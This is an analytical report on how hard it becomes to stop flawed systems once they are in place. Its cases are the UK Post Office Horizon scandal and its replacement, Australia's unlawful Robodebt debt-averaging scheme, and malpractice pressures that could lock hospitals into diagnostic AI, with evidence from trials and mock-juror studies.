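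The people making the decisions also did not expect to pay. LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout* reported in July 2026 that the government had funded about £1.5 billion of redress and that Fujitsu had not yet paid any compensation directly to sub-postmasters. Until then, the sub-postmasters had borne nearly all the harm. In the stopping condition, the operator counted a small share of *H* and a growing *S*.

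Sir Wyn's 2025 report found that senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nonetheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", he wrote. The report dealt mainly with the effects on victims and with redress, and the inquiry was still under way in July 2026. Managers have also had to consider their own legal position. Headlines in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* at the end of November 2026 reported that a police investigation was focusing on 15 suspects.

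An institution can have reason to resist admitting a fault even after the system is retired. Capture went out of use when Horizon replaced it. Yet Beamish told the Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal against a Capture conviction, although the government had already agreed to compensate Capture's victims. There are probably fewer than 30 such cases, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript.

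This makes Horizon different from a scheme that is itself unlawful, where ending the scheme concedes that it was unlawful. The Post Office could change Horizon without conceding anything, as it did in 2010 and 2017. It was more tightly locked in to its account of the past than to any version of the software. But the two kinds of lock-in were connected, because managers who maintain that a system is sound cannot easily argue for spending hundreds of millions on a new one.

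### Bates v Post Office

In 2009 a group of former sub-postmasters formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, as Infolaw's *The Post Office Horizon scandal* recounts. Its leader, Alan Bates, had lost his branch in north Wales after disputing Horizon's figures. Eventually 555 claimants sued the Post Office together in the High Court.

The presumption can be rebutted, and these claimants did so as a group, which no defendant had managed alone. Outside investors paid their costs in return for a share of any award. The court made the Post Office hand over Fujitsu's records of known errors, which lone defendants had not seen. Each side's computing expert analysed the records and could then match documented faults against the accounts of particular branches.

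In December 2019 the court ruled that Horizon contained "bugs, errors and defects" and that there was a "material risk" that it had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, according to The London Economic's *Post Office pay £47m to extend Horizon IT contract for another year*. Mr Justice Fraser found that the original Horizon was not remotely robust. He considered the version introduced in 2017 much better, which bears on whether the Post Office was reckless to keep using it afterwards.

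The Post Office spent about £100 million fighting the case, according to Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses*. It settled for £57.75 million, but the claimants kept only about £12 million after paying their lawyers and funders. The judgment did not overturn any conviction, but it gave the convicted the evidence they had lacked. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. In May 2024 Parliament took the very unusual step of quashing hundreds more by statute, so that people did not have to appeal one by one. One woman in Northumberland, whom the Post Office had prosecuted in 1998, received her letter only in February 2026.

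### Replacing Horizon

Horizon is still running at the end of 2026, seven years after the ruling, and the reasons are now mostly economic. Every branch needs it to take payments and balance its books, and the Post Office has no fallback that could do this across the network while engineers build a replacement.

Fujitsu had received contracts worth £2.44 billion since 1999, an average of more than £90 million a year, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*. In about 2021 the Post Office announced that it would build its own replacement, New Branch IT, and planned to leave Horizon by March 2025. It abandoned the project after the cost and complexity grew. It then had to extend its arrangement with Fujitsu twice, first by a year and then, late in 2025, by another year to March 2027 for £47 million. The BBC's sources expected that the arrangement might have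 to run into 2028.

A government spokesperson blamed past under-investment, which ministers could not put right overnight. This is close to what David described in the case of the millennium bug. The replacement programme that the Post Office put out to tender in 2025 was worth £492 million, or more than ten years of extensions at £47 million each, so in any one year the extension looks like the cheap option. (The comparison flatters the extension a little, because the £492 million also pays a new company to run Horizon in the meantime.)

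The programme has two parts. Accenture, a consulting and technology company, is taking over the running of Horizon from Fujitsu and developing its central systems, under a contract that runs until 2031 and is worth up to £322.8 million. The American company OneView Commerce is to supply new till software. Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026) reported at the end of June that the Post Office had again put off signing the software contract. OneView Commerce (2026) announced the signing on 24 August, valuing the deal at £141 million before tax, and said the partners were still drawing up detailed plans and timelines. Branches will receive the new system in phases.

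The Post Office therefore expects to end its dependence on Fujitsu well before its dependence on Horizon. For a while after Fujitsu leaves, sub-postmasters will use its system under another company's management. Accenture's contract allows two one-year extensions if the transition is not finished, which would take it to 2033.

Other parts of government are in a similar position. Fujitsu promised after the scandal not to bid for new public contracts, but the promise does not cover existing customers. LBC reported that the company was seeking a £61 million renewal for a system that processes self-assessment tax returns.

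### The attempt to change the presumption

The presumption that computers work correctly, which helped to convict the sub-postmasters, remained in force after their convictions were overturned. Ministers in two governments defended it in similar terms. Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, said in April 2024 that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so changing the burden of proof would impede prosecutors. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, for Labour, warned of unnecessary delays that December. The Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence from January to April 2025.

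In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed simply restoring section 69. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister, replied in a speech reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). She accepted that the presumption can create "an enormous obstacle for defendants", but pointed out that computer evidence now ranges from bank accounting software to text messages, emails, medical records, driving-licence printouts and the police's own criminal records. If prosecutors had to prove the soundness of every phone and database, she said, the criminal courts could come to a standstill. She saw a stronger case for change where a conviction rests solely or mainly on a computer's output, as it often did with Horizon.

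Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, drew the opposite conclusion from the volume of digital evidence, asking how evidence so pervasive could be allowed to "remain above the law". Levitt had written to Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who had campaigned alongside Beamish, that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that German systems must pass formal tests, and that India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Arbuthnot observed that these countries' criminal courts had not ground to a halt. This is a good reply to the strongest version of the minister's warning, but it doesn't show how much time the requirements take up in routine cases.

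In March, Chakrabarti proposed a narrower amendment, which Parallel Parliament sets out. It would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence without further proof where nobody challenged it or nobody reasonably could. In the remaining cases, the court would have had to satisfy itself that the evidence was reliable. This answers most of the objection about text messages, since few defendants dispute that a message is genuine. She withdrew the amendment after Levitt undertook to deal with the matter through the rules of court procedure. Arbuthnot accepted this but said it left in place the "absurdity" of treating computers as reliable when everyone knows they often are not.

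The rules are unlikely to remove the presumption. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* show that members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case and approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. The draft is meant to make prosecutors comply with existing provisions of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, one of which expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set. The committee met again in June to sign that summer's rules. The minutes of that meeting record no further discussion of computer evidence, but they do record the committee's view that procedure rules cannot decide whether expert evidence is admissible, which is a matter for the common law. The same limit presumably applies to computer evidence.

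A similar proposal from outside Parliament, Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, would also require justification only when somebody challenges computer evidence. The party relying on the evidence would then have to justify it by disclosing documents that any well-managed system would already have, which for Horizon would have meant the error records. The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, wants additional certification of AI systems against international standards.

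A rule that applies only after a challenge still depends on the defendant being able to make one. In March, Kidron asked the minister how a person could assert that a system had made a mistake without proper access to it. In Horizon's case, Fujitsu could have printed out a log that contained the answer. An AI model may have no such log, and its provider may know little more than the defendant about why it produced a particular output.

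## Robodebt: a scheme whose end meant admitting it was unlawful

Through Robodebt, the Australian government wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. Horizon is hard to switch off partly because every post office branch needs it to do business, but the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, could have stopped sending the Robodebt demands on any day and gone on paying benefits as before. It kept the scheme going for more than four years, although a government lawyer had doubted the legality of the method before the scheme began. Stopping was hard mainly because the government would have had to concede that the scheme was unlawful.

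### How averaging produced false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so recipients report their wages every two weeks. For the years the scheme covered, the department had only yearly totals from the tax office to check those reports against. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of an investigation into six people involved, the department bridged the gap as follows:

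1. It took a recipient's total wages for the year from the tax office's records.
2. It spread that total evenly over the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with the wages the person had reported for each fortnight.
4. Where the average was higher, it invited the person to show that they had not under-reported.
5. If they failed to show this, it demanded repayment of the benefit that the supposed extra wages would have cost them.

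In an example with invented figures, a casual worker picks fruit for the first half of the year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight and claiming no benefit. For the remaining 13 fortnights she has no work, truthfully reports no wages and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly wages above A$100. Her wages for the year total A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit to A$50. The department would therefore conclude that it had overpaid her by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights and demand A$5,850, although she owed nothing.

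A man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year and hid it while claiming would have the same yearly total, but his debt would be real. Averaging is therefore reliable only with other evidence that the income was steady. Before Robodebt, officials seldom used it, and usually with the recipient's agreement. In 2014 the department compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95 percent differed.

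The fourth step turned these errors into debts. Terry Carney, a law professor who heard welfare appeals as a tribunal member, argued that in law the practical burden of proof lay with Centrelink, and the courts later vindicated him (Carney, 2020). The department shifted that burden to recipients, who had to find payslips for jobs held as far back as 2010. In late 2016, Parliament removed the six-year limit on recovering such debts. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 percent of recipients did not respond to the department's attempts to reach them. Under the scheme, failing to respond could be enough to create a debt, even though the department could legally get the fortnightly pay records itself.

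The rule was simple enough to work out on paper, and its makers knew exactly how it worked. Unlike with Horizon, no engineer had to search an error log to discover why a debt was wrong. But the people affected received a demand without a usable account of the calculation, while officials insisted publicly that the department had not changed how it assessed income.

### Eight chances to stop

Officials raised legal problems with the scheme before the government approved it. In 2014 a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". In January 2015 Social Services officials told Human Services that the plan would need new legislation. Human Services staff then removed the references to averaging from the proposal. In March a cabinet committee approved a version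 that promised no change to how the department calculated overpayments.

From then on, the budget included the scheme's expected savings. The government counted on A$4.77 billion from the scheme and its extensions up to 2022, and in late 2016 it relied on part of this in its plan to balance the budget. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later examined the effect on the department. The focus on savings meant that it was "never an option to stop", according to a summary of the inquiry's findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The scheme in fact saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and wind up, a net loss of A$565 million.

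By January 2017 newspapers were running many stories about people disputing their debts. The department suspended averaging for some reviews from February to August while it improved the process, so it could pause without conceding anything. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry, and the two departments misled his office about the legal advice. In April he reported that the scheme was operating within the law. Both departments cited his report to defend the scheme for the next two years.

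Meanwhile the department was losing cases. On 8 March 2017 Carney, of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt and directed the department to recalculate using fortnightly pay records. Its lawyers found no grounds for appeal, so it accepted the ruling for that one person and went on averaging for everyone else. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* notes that the tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, but an appeal to its next tier would have made the findings public. Bill Shorten, the minister for government services after the 2022 election, told Parliament that the tribunal had rejected averaging in 424 cases (Department of Social Services, *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*).

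When the department accepted a loss, it gave up only one debt, but an appeal could have ended the whole scheme. In 2018, an official advising on another lost case noted that an appeal would bring the legality question into the open and undermine the "whole approach". Social Services dropped that appeal. In August 2018, an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, sent Social Services draft advice on averaging. The department paid for the advice but never had it finalised, and debts went out for another fifteen months.

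In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a Melbourne woman, asked the Federal Court to rule on her debt. In March government solicitors advised that she had good prospects of winning. The department dropped the debt, which avoided a ruling on whether averaging was legal, as InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reported from the inquiry's hearings. Deanna Amato filed a similar case in June. The solicitors had also recommended asking a senior barrister about the scheme as a whole, but the department took five months to send the question to the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser in court. He answered on 24 September that averaging did not comply with the law, and another barrister advised that there was no arguable defence to Amato's claim.

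On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. Lawyers filed a class action the same day. Later that month the government agreed to court orders declaring Amato's debt invalid, and it closed what remained of the scheme in June 2020.

### What each month added to the price

A department that ends a debt collection scheme because it is unlawful also concedes that every earlier debt of the same kind was unlawful, and it must refund the money. The cost of stopping Robodebt therefore grew with each debt it raised. According to the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission, the department began about 220,000 online reviews before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards. If refunds were proportional to reviews, which is only roughly true, stopping at the start of 2017 would have meant repaying about A$144 million. By the end, the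 sum was A$751 million.

The Royal Commission concluded that in early 2017 the government should have abandoned the scheme or changed it drastically. Four fifths of the online reviews came after that.

In total the government pursued about 433,000 people and took money from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023). The sums, from The New Daily (2025), Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* and TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*, are these:

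| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debts wrongly raised, all since refunded or cancelled | A$1.76 billion |
| Part of those debts that the government had collected | at least A$751 million |
| Compensation in the first settlement, agreed in 2020 | A$112 million |
| Compensation in the second settlement, agreed in 2025 | A$475 million |
| Legal and administrative costs of the second settlement | up to A$73.5 million |

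Refunds, compensation and the second settlement's costs come to about A$1.4 billion in cash. TRT World's total of A$2.4 billion evidently includes uncollected debts that the government cancelled. The A$1.2 billion in older reports is the total of the first settlement, as estimated at the time.

The second settlement came about because the Royal Commission uncovered evidence that the claimants did not have in 2020. Their lawyers appealed against the first settlement in 2024, and the Federal Court approved its replacement in June 2026. Most payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

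Refunds alone gave the department no financial reason to stop early. If it had stopped in 2017, it would have repaid the A$144 million collected by then. Instead it collected about A$607 million more and repaid A$751 million, which left it in the same financial position. If the scheme had never been exposed, the department would have kept all the money. However, the two settlements added A$587 million in compensation. Assuming that an early stop would have required no compensation, continuing had the better expected financial result only if the chance of exposure was below about 56 percent. This calculation leaves out the cost of running the scheme, and there is no sign that any official made it.

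### Did the officials know?

The rival explanation is that officials did not know the scheme was unlawful, or never asked. Much of the evidence up to 2016 fits it. The staff who devised the scheme were not lawyers and thought that a section of the Social Security Act allowed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission blamed their branch's "profound ignorance" of the law and a rushed timetable. The Australian broadcaster SBS reported from the hearings that Human Services sought legal advice three times in 2015 but never asked outright whether averaging was lawful. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the first settlement in 2021, he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and wrote that a blunder is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

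Pressure for savings, along with some deceit, explains the scheme's launch in 2015 better than fear of repaying old debts, which cannot have been a motive because there were none to repay. The anti-corruption commission found that a general manager at Human Services had deliberately misled Social Services about whether the scheme would use averaging.

Ignorance is a weaker explanation from 2017 onwards. That January an acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging, the first such request the department had made. The Royal Commission found that the permanent head then halted the work, out of concern that the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful. A year later a new head asked the chief counsel whether the scheme was lawful, and the counsel assured her that it was. In the Commission's view, frank advice in 2018 would have raised the question of why the counsel had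 not given it in 2017. The delay had made an admission more damaging to the counsel's career, much as it had for the department.

The anti-corruption commission reviewed these events in 2026 and was more cautious than the Royal Commission. It cleared four people of corrupt conduct, including the permanent head, the chief counsel and Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to cabinet as minister and later became prime minister. It found against only two people, the general manager and a deputy head of Social Services who had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It accepted many of the Royal Commission's criticisms but treated the conduct as serious maladministration, not corruption.

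After 2016 the two explanations overlap, because an official who fears the answer has a reason not to ask. In the stopping condition, not asking keeps the demonstrable probability of a fault low while the cost of stopping rises. The evidence is much better for fear of exposure than for worry about a refund bill. The official summary describes savings targets, embarrassment and careers as motives, but does not describe anyone adding up the refunds. Clear advice also had some effect, since the government stopped averaging incomes eight weeks after the Solicitor-General's opinion. But the minister responsible did not see the opinion for the first five weeks. He probably told officials that the government would "double down", which the Royal Commission took to mean finding debts by other means and admitting no error. Morrison apologised to Parliament in 2020 without admitting legal liability.

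### The findings and the reforms

Catherine Holmes, the former Queensland chief justice who led the Royal Commission, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of a legal basis. She also found that the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the privacy regulator had done nothing effective to hinder the scheme. She linked three suicides to it and was confident there had been others.

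Several of the royal commission's recommendations would make it harder for officials to avoid finding out that a scheme is unlawful. Departments should finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not, and the successor to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal should publish significant welfare rulings. Proposals to cabinet should include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation. The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. By February 2026 it had made the changes to budget rules and Ombudsman investigations, and most of those for government lawyers.

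Reform of automated decisions is further behind. Holmes wanted a common legal framework, published rules and algorithms, and a body to audit the systems. Public consultation on a framework ended in January 2025, but by November 2026 the government had set no date for a draft law, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news agency report. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September 2026. It would require agencies to tell people when a decision was automated, explain it and let them seek a review. The House of Representatives was still considering the bill in November. That month the Centre for Public Integrity, a research group, warned that the government risked repeating Robodebt. It cited a tool that sets the level of home care for older Australians. The tool often underestimates what they need,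 and the human assessors who use it may not correct the result.

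## Medical AI and the risk of being sued for not using it

Horizon and Robodebt were hard to stop partly because stopping meant admitting past wrongs. Medical AI could also become hard to stop because a hospital that switches off a diagnostic system, or never buys one, might be sued by a patient whose illness the system would have caught. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) argued that ordinary malpractice law would push hospitals into depending on machines that nobody could check or do without. No court is known to have decided such a case, but there is now evidence on most steps of their argument.

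### Negligence and the tugboat radios

A person is negligent if they owe someone a duty of care and injure them by failing to take reasonable care. Medical malpractice is negligence by a health professional. The patient must show that the doctor failed to meet the standard of care and that this caused the injury. The standard of care is the skill and care that a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty would use in similar circumstances. A bad outcome alone does not prove malpractice, since some patients die even with the best treatment.

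The definition leaves open whether "reasonable" care is simply usual care. An American appeal court addressed that question in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 the *Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. The crews had brought their own radios, but these did not work, so they missed a forecast of strong winds that should have sent them to shelter. Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner had done what nearly everyone did. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway, noting that a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. A whole trade, he wrote, "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and the courts must decide what care requires. Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper* reproduces much of the opinion for economics students.

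In a 1947 case, Hand gave a more general test, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. It has the same form as the condition for stopping an AI system. Suppose a hospital reads 20,000 head scans a year, and a model costing $30 a scan would catch ten brain bleeds that its radiologists miss. If each missed bleed does $400,000 of harm, a hospital that doesn't use the model is declining to spend $600,000 to prevent $4 million of harm. Leaving false alarms aside, that would be negligent under Hand's test.

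Medicine was long an exception. American courts usually accepted that a doctor who followed the customs of the profession had not been negligent, and for many years they compared doctors only with others in similar communities. Since the 1970s, more states have moved towards asking what a reasonable doctor would do, and by 2009 almost half had adopted that standard. Courts can also change their minds quickly about a technology. In 1910 a Washington state court would not treat the lack of an X-ray as clear negligence, because doctors testified that they used X-rays only as an extreme precaution. By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to take one could be enough to support a negligence case.

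### How a duty to use AI could end in dependence

Froomkin and colleagues consider a model that diagnoses some condition better than doctors do, by a statistically significant margin. Once trials show this, a patient whose cancer a radiologist missed can argue that the hospital should have used the model. Pressure on hospitals to use it would probably build faster than it did for MRI, because a hospital can send its images to the model over a network without installing a new machine. Early MRI scanners cost about $3 million installed, yet in many cases it became malpractice not to use one.

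At first the hospital keeps its doctors to check the AI's results, so it pays for both the doctors and the AI. To recover the expense, it gives each doctor more cases, and the checks become cursory. A doctor who overrules the model also takes a serious legal risk, because if she is wrong, the patient's lawyer can show that the hospital already had the right answer. She learns to defer to the model, and the hospital and its insurers eventually question whether to keep paying her.

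As the jobs disappear, students choose other specialties and the training programmes shrink. This damages the models too, because radiology models generally learn from images that human experts have labelled. When a sharper scanner comes out, a radiologist can read its images with little trouble, but a model has to learn from a new set of labelled examples, and by then few people may be able to label them. An old model could label images for a new one, but only if many patients had both the old scan and the new one. Taking a second photograph of someone's skin is only inconvenient, but a second CT scan would expose them to extra radiation.

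The problem gets worse if models choose treatments as well as diagnoses. A system that always recommends the same drug for a certain cancer produces no new evidence on whether radiotherapy would have worked better. Froomkin and colleagues claimed that people could no longer be confident of such a system's quality and might not notice that a better treatment existed, though they did not claim that the system must deteriorate.

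The standard of care would lock hospitals into using a good AI model, but not any particular company's. A hospital could easily change suppliers but would be unable to return to human diagnosis.

Equitable Growth, an American research organisation, published an early objection that humans would stay involved because they judge afterwards whether a diagnosis was right. The objection is strong where a biopsy or operation soon confirms or rules out the diagnosis. It is weaker for a missed tumour, which may go unnoticed for years, and a hospital could keep following a bad model during that time.

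### How good the systems are, and how common

The strongest evidence that AI improves diagnosis comes from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women either to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI. The trial did not measure deaths. In a randomised trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer, in 54.8 percent of patients with AI and 40.4 percent without it.

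Both trials compared doctors using AI with doctors working without it. They support a duty to use AI alongside doctors, but Froomkin and colleagues assume more than that in their later steps. There is evidence for machines working alone on narrower tasks. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, an autonomous system for detecting eye disease caught 87.2 percent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of people without the disease, with no specialist reading the images.

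Good figures for the use of diagnostic AI are scarce. CAFE, an American publisher, cites an American Medical Association survey in which 66 percent of physicians used AI, but that counts every kind of use, not just diagnosis. Chinese hospitals have deployed the language model DeepSeek on a large scale. Diagnostic AI in 2026 is in a similar position to radios on tugs in 1928, when, as Hand put it, "some had them, some did not".

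### What mock jurors punish

With so few real lawsuits to study, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. The best-known experiment on missed diagnoses appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025, and Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes it. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues gave 1,334 people one of two invented cases, in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer and the patient's side was suing. Each participant read one of five versions and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The shares siding with the patient come from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*:

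| What the jurors were told | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors were harshest on radiologists who had overruled a correct AI. Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong made them considerably less harsh in the brain-bleed case but only slightly less harsh in the cancer case. When the AI had also missed the problem, this had no statistically significant effect on how jurors judged the radiologist unless they knew its error rate.

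The experiment gives only indirect evidence about a duty to buy AI. Jurors did not treat radiologists without AI more harshly than radiologists whose AI had failed, but nobody told them that a better system had been available, as a patient's lawyer would. AI also creates a new kind of evidence against a hospital, a correct flag that the radiologist dismissed. Whether that outweighs the errors AI prevents depends on how often radiologists act on its flags. If radiologists working alone missed 100 bleeds, and every miss went before jurors like these, patients would win 56 of the cases. If a model flagged 60 of those bleeds and the radiologists wrongly dismissed ten of the flags, they would miss 50 bleeds, and patients would win about 7 of the ten flagged cases and 20 of the other 40. The radiologists would have to dismiss about 50 of the 60 correct flags before they lost more cases with AI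 than without it.

Hospitals are therefore legally safer if they buy AI and then defer to it, much as Froomkin and colleagues expected. A hospital can end up in a trial if a correct alert is dismissed, whereas accepting a false alarm usually means another test for the patient. Missed findings are the errors most likely to lead to malpractice claims in radiology.

Experiments on treatment provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, showed American adults a case in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose and the patient was harmed. The AI advised either the standard dose or an unusual one. The 1,356 participants in the analysis rated the doctor's reasonableness on a seven-point scale. When the advice was standard, doctors who accepted it scored 5.77 on average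 and those who rejected it scored 3.87. When the advice was unusual, the scores were closer, at 5.09 for accepting and 4.55 for rejecting.

A later replication, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), found smaller gaps. It presented the same case in 2023 and 2024 to 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The Americans rated accepting standard advice 5.45 and rejecting it 4.74. The German doctors also rated accepting it higher, which matters because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. All three groups rated accepting and rejecting unusual advice about equally.

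Both studies used short written cases, without the opposing expert witnesses or jury deliberation of a real trial, and most real claims settle. In both, the hospital already had the AI, so the results do not show whether jurors would blame a hospital for not having it.

### The case that the law slows adoption

W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and I. Glenn Cohen predicted the opposite in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2019. They argued that malpractice law favours standard care, so a doctor takes on extra risk by following an AI's advice to depart from it. The law therefore discourages doctors from using AI where it would help most, because its advice is most valuable when it differs from what they would have done without it.

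The juror experiments weaken part of this argument, since participants did not punish doctors for accepting unusual advice. But many American states still give weight to customary medical practice, and the experiments did not test the decision to buy a system.

The two predictions may also describe different stages of adoption. Where courts defer to custom, doctors take a legal risk by departing from the majority, which means using AI while few doctors do and refusing it once most do. Lawsuits would then work like the increasing returns in Arthur's model, holding adoption back until it passed a threshold and then pushing the remaining hospitals to adopt. In states where the standard is what a reasonable doctor would do, a court could require AI before its use was common, as Hand did with radios. Malpractice rules seem to affect what doctors do. Froomkin and colleagues cite research showing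 that when states replaced custom with a national standard, their doctors' rate of adopting innovations moved towards the national average.

It may be harder to remove a technology from the standard of care than to add it. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of a baby's heartbeat during labour would halve deaths in labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those hopes, but the malpractice verdicts continued, and hospitals were still using the monitors in about 85 percent of American births. Froomkin and colleagues present this history only as a criticism some doctors make of the courts. It is also the closest medical precedent for a locked-in AI system, because an obstetrician who believed the later studies still had a legal reason to use the monitor.

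### Whether doctors lose the skill

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland, which compared procedures done without AI before and after clinics introduced it. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. That is a large drop if AI caused it, but the study had no comparison group of clinics that never adopted AI, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of it. Sánchez classes the result as a signal from a single study, not a demonstrated effect.

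If this loss of skill is real, it raises the cost of stopping. In the hospital example, switching off the model soon after buying it would bring back ten missed bleeds and $4 million of harm a year. If the radiologists had since lost enough skill to miss six more, the harm would be $6.4 million a year. Patients would also have a stronger legal case, because the doctors would be performing worse than before the hospital bought the model.

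The prediction that the specialists will disappear has less support. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists. Froomkin and colleagues cite a Canadian survey in which fear of AI put many medical students off the specialty, but also note that in 2017–18 American radiology programmes drew their highest share of applicants since 2010. Hospitals still employ radiologists a decade after Hinton's remark. The fall in reading workload in the Swedish trial is a better reason to expect fewer radiologists, though a country short of them might instead screen more women.

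Nobody has yet shown that the supply of human-labelled data is drying up, but there is better evidence that AI systems are hard to check. Sánchez describes experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong, and another in which even doctors trained to understand AI followed its mistakes. Outside researchers also tested a model that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It scored 0.63 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and routine use had not exposed this poor performance.

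The Swedish trial could show that AI helped because radiologists read the scans of half the women without it. If every clinic came to rely on AI and radiologists fell out of practice, a later trial would have no comparison group for testing a new model.

### Courts, regulators and the first complaints

The lawsuits that would settle the matter have hardly begun, and Tacconelli and colleagues used invented cases partly because there were too few real negligence cases involving medical AI. That may change quickly, since the first lawsuits over new imaging technologies have been coming sooner. In Cook County, Illinois, the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction, over CT after eight years and over MRI after four, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. Those lawsuits arose from using the technology, and claims over not using it would presumably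 come later.

British regulators have so far dealt with doctors who used AI, not with any who refused to. The General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, received eight complaints about allegedly inappropriate use in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026, according to HSJ, a magazine for health service managers. It closed six of the first eight without an investigation. The organisations that defend doctors in negligence cases warn that a faulty AI tool is no excuse, and they call AI "just another tool" (Pye, 2026, *Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn*). One of them, the Medical Protection Society, has asked the government to ensure that doctors are not automatically liable when someone else's tool causes harm, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*.

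Legal opinion is divided on the duty to use medical AI. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, an article on English law, argues that a better average record cannot by itself oblige a doctor to use a system. It would make the duty depend on endorsement by medical institutions and on minimum standards of transparency. An institution could then release doctors from the duty by withdrawing its endorsement. American obstetricians had no such release with heartbeat monitors. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*, by a group of radiologists, accepts that failing to use a high-performing system could one day breach the duty of care.

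### Requiring a doctor as well as a machine

Froomkin and colleagues considered a rule that failing to use AI is never malpractice. They rejected it because it would remove a reason to adopt systems that help patients, and hospitals would still want to replace doctors to save money. They also considered protecting doctors from liability for overruling a model unless they are grossly negligent, but feared that doctors would overrule it too often.

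They preferred to set the standard of care as a model plus meaningful review by a human doctor. A hospital that dropped its radiologists would then fall below the standard even if its model was more accurate than they were. A doctor who overruled the model would have to defend her decision on the facts of the case, but the disagreement alone would not be a breach. Cases where she correctly overruled the model would also provide new training data. China already has a similar rule. *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* explains that a qualified doctor must make the final diagnosis and may use AI only as a reference.

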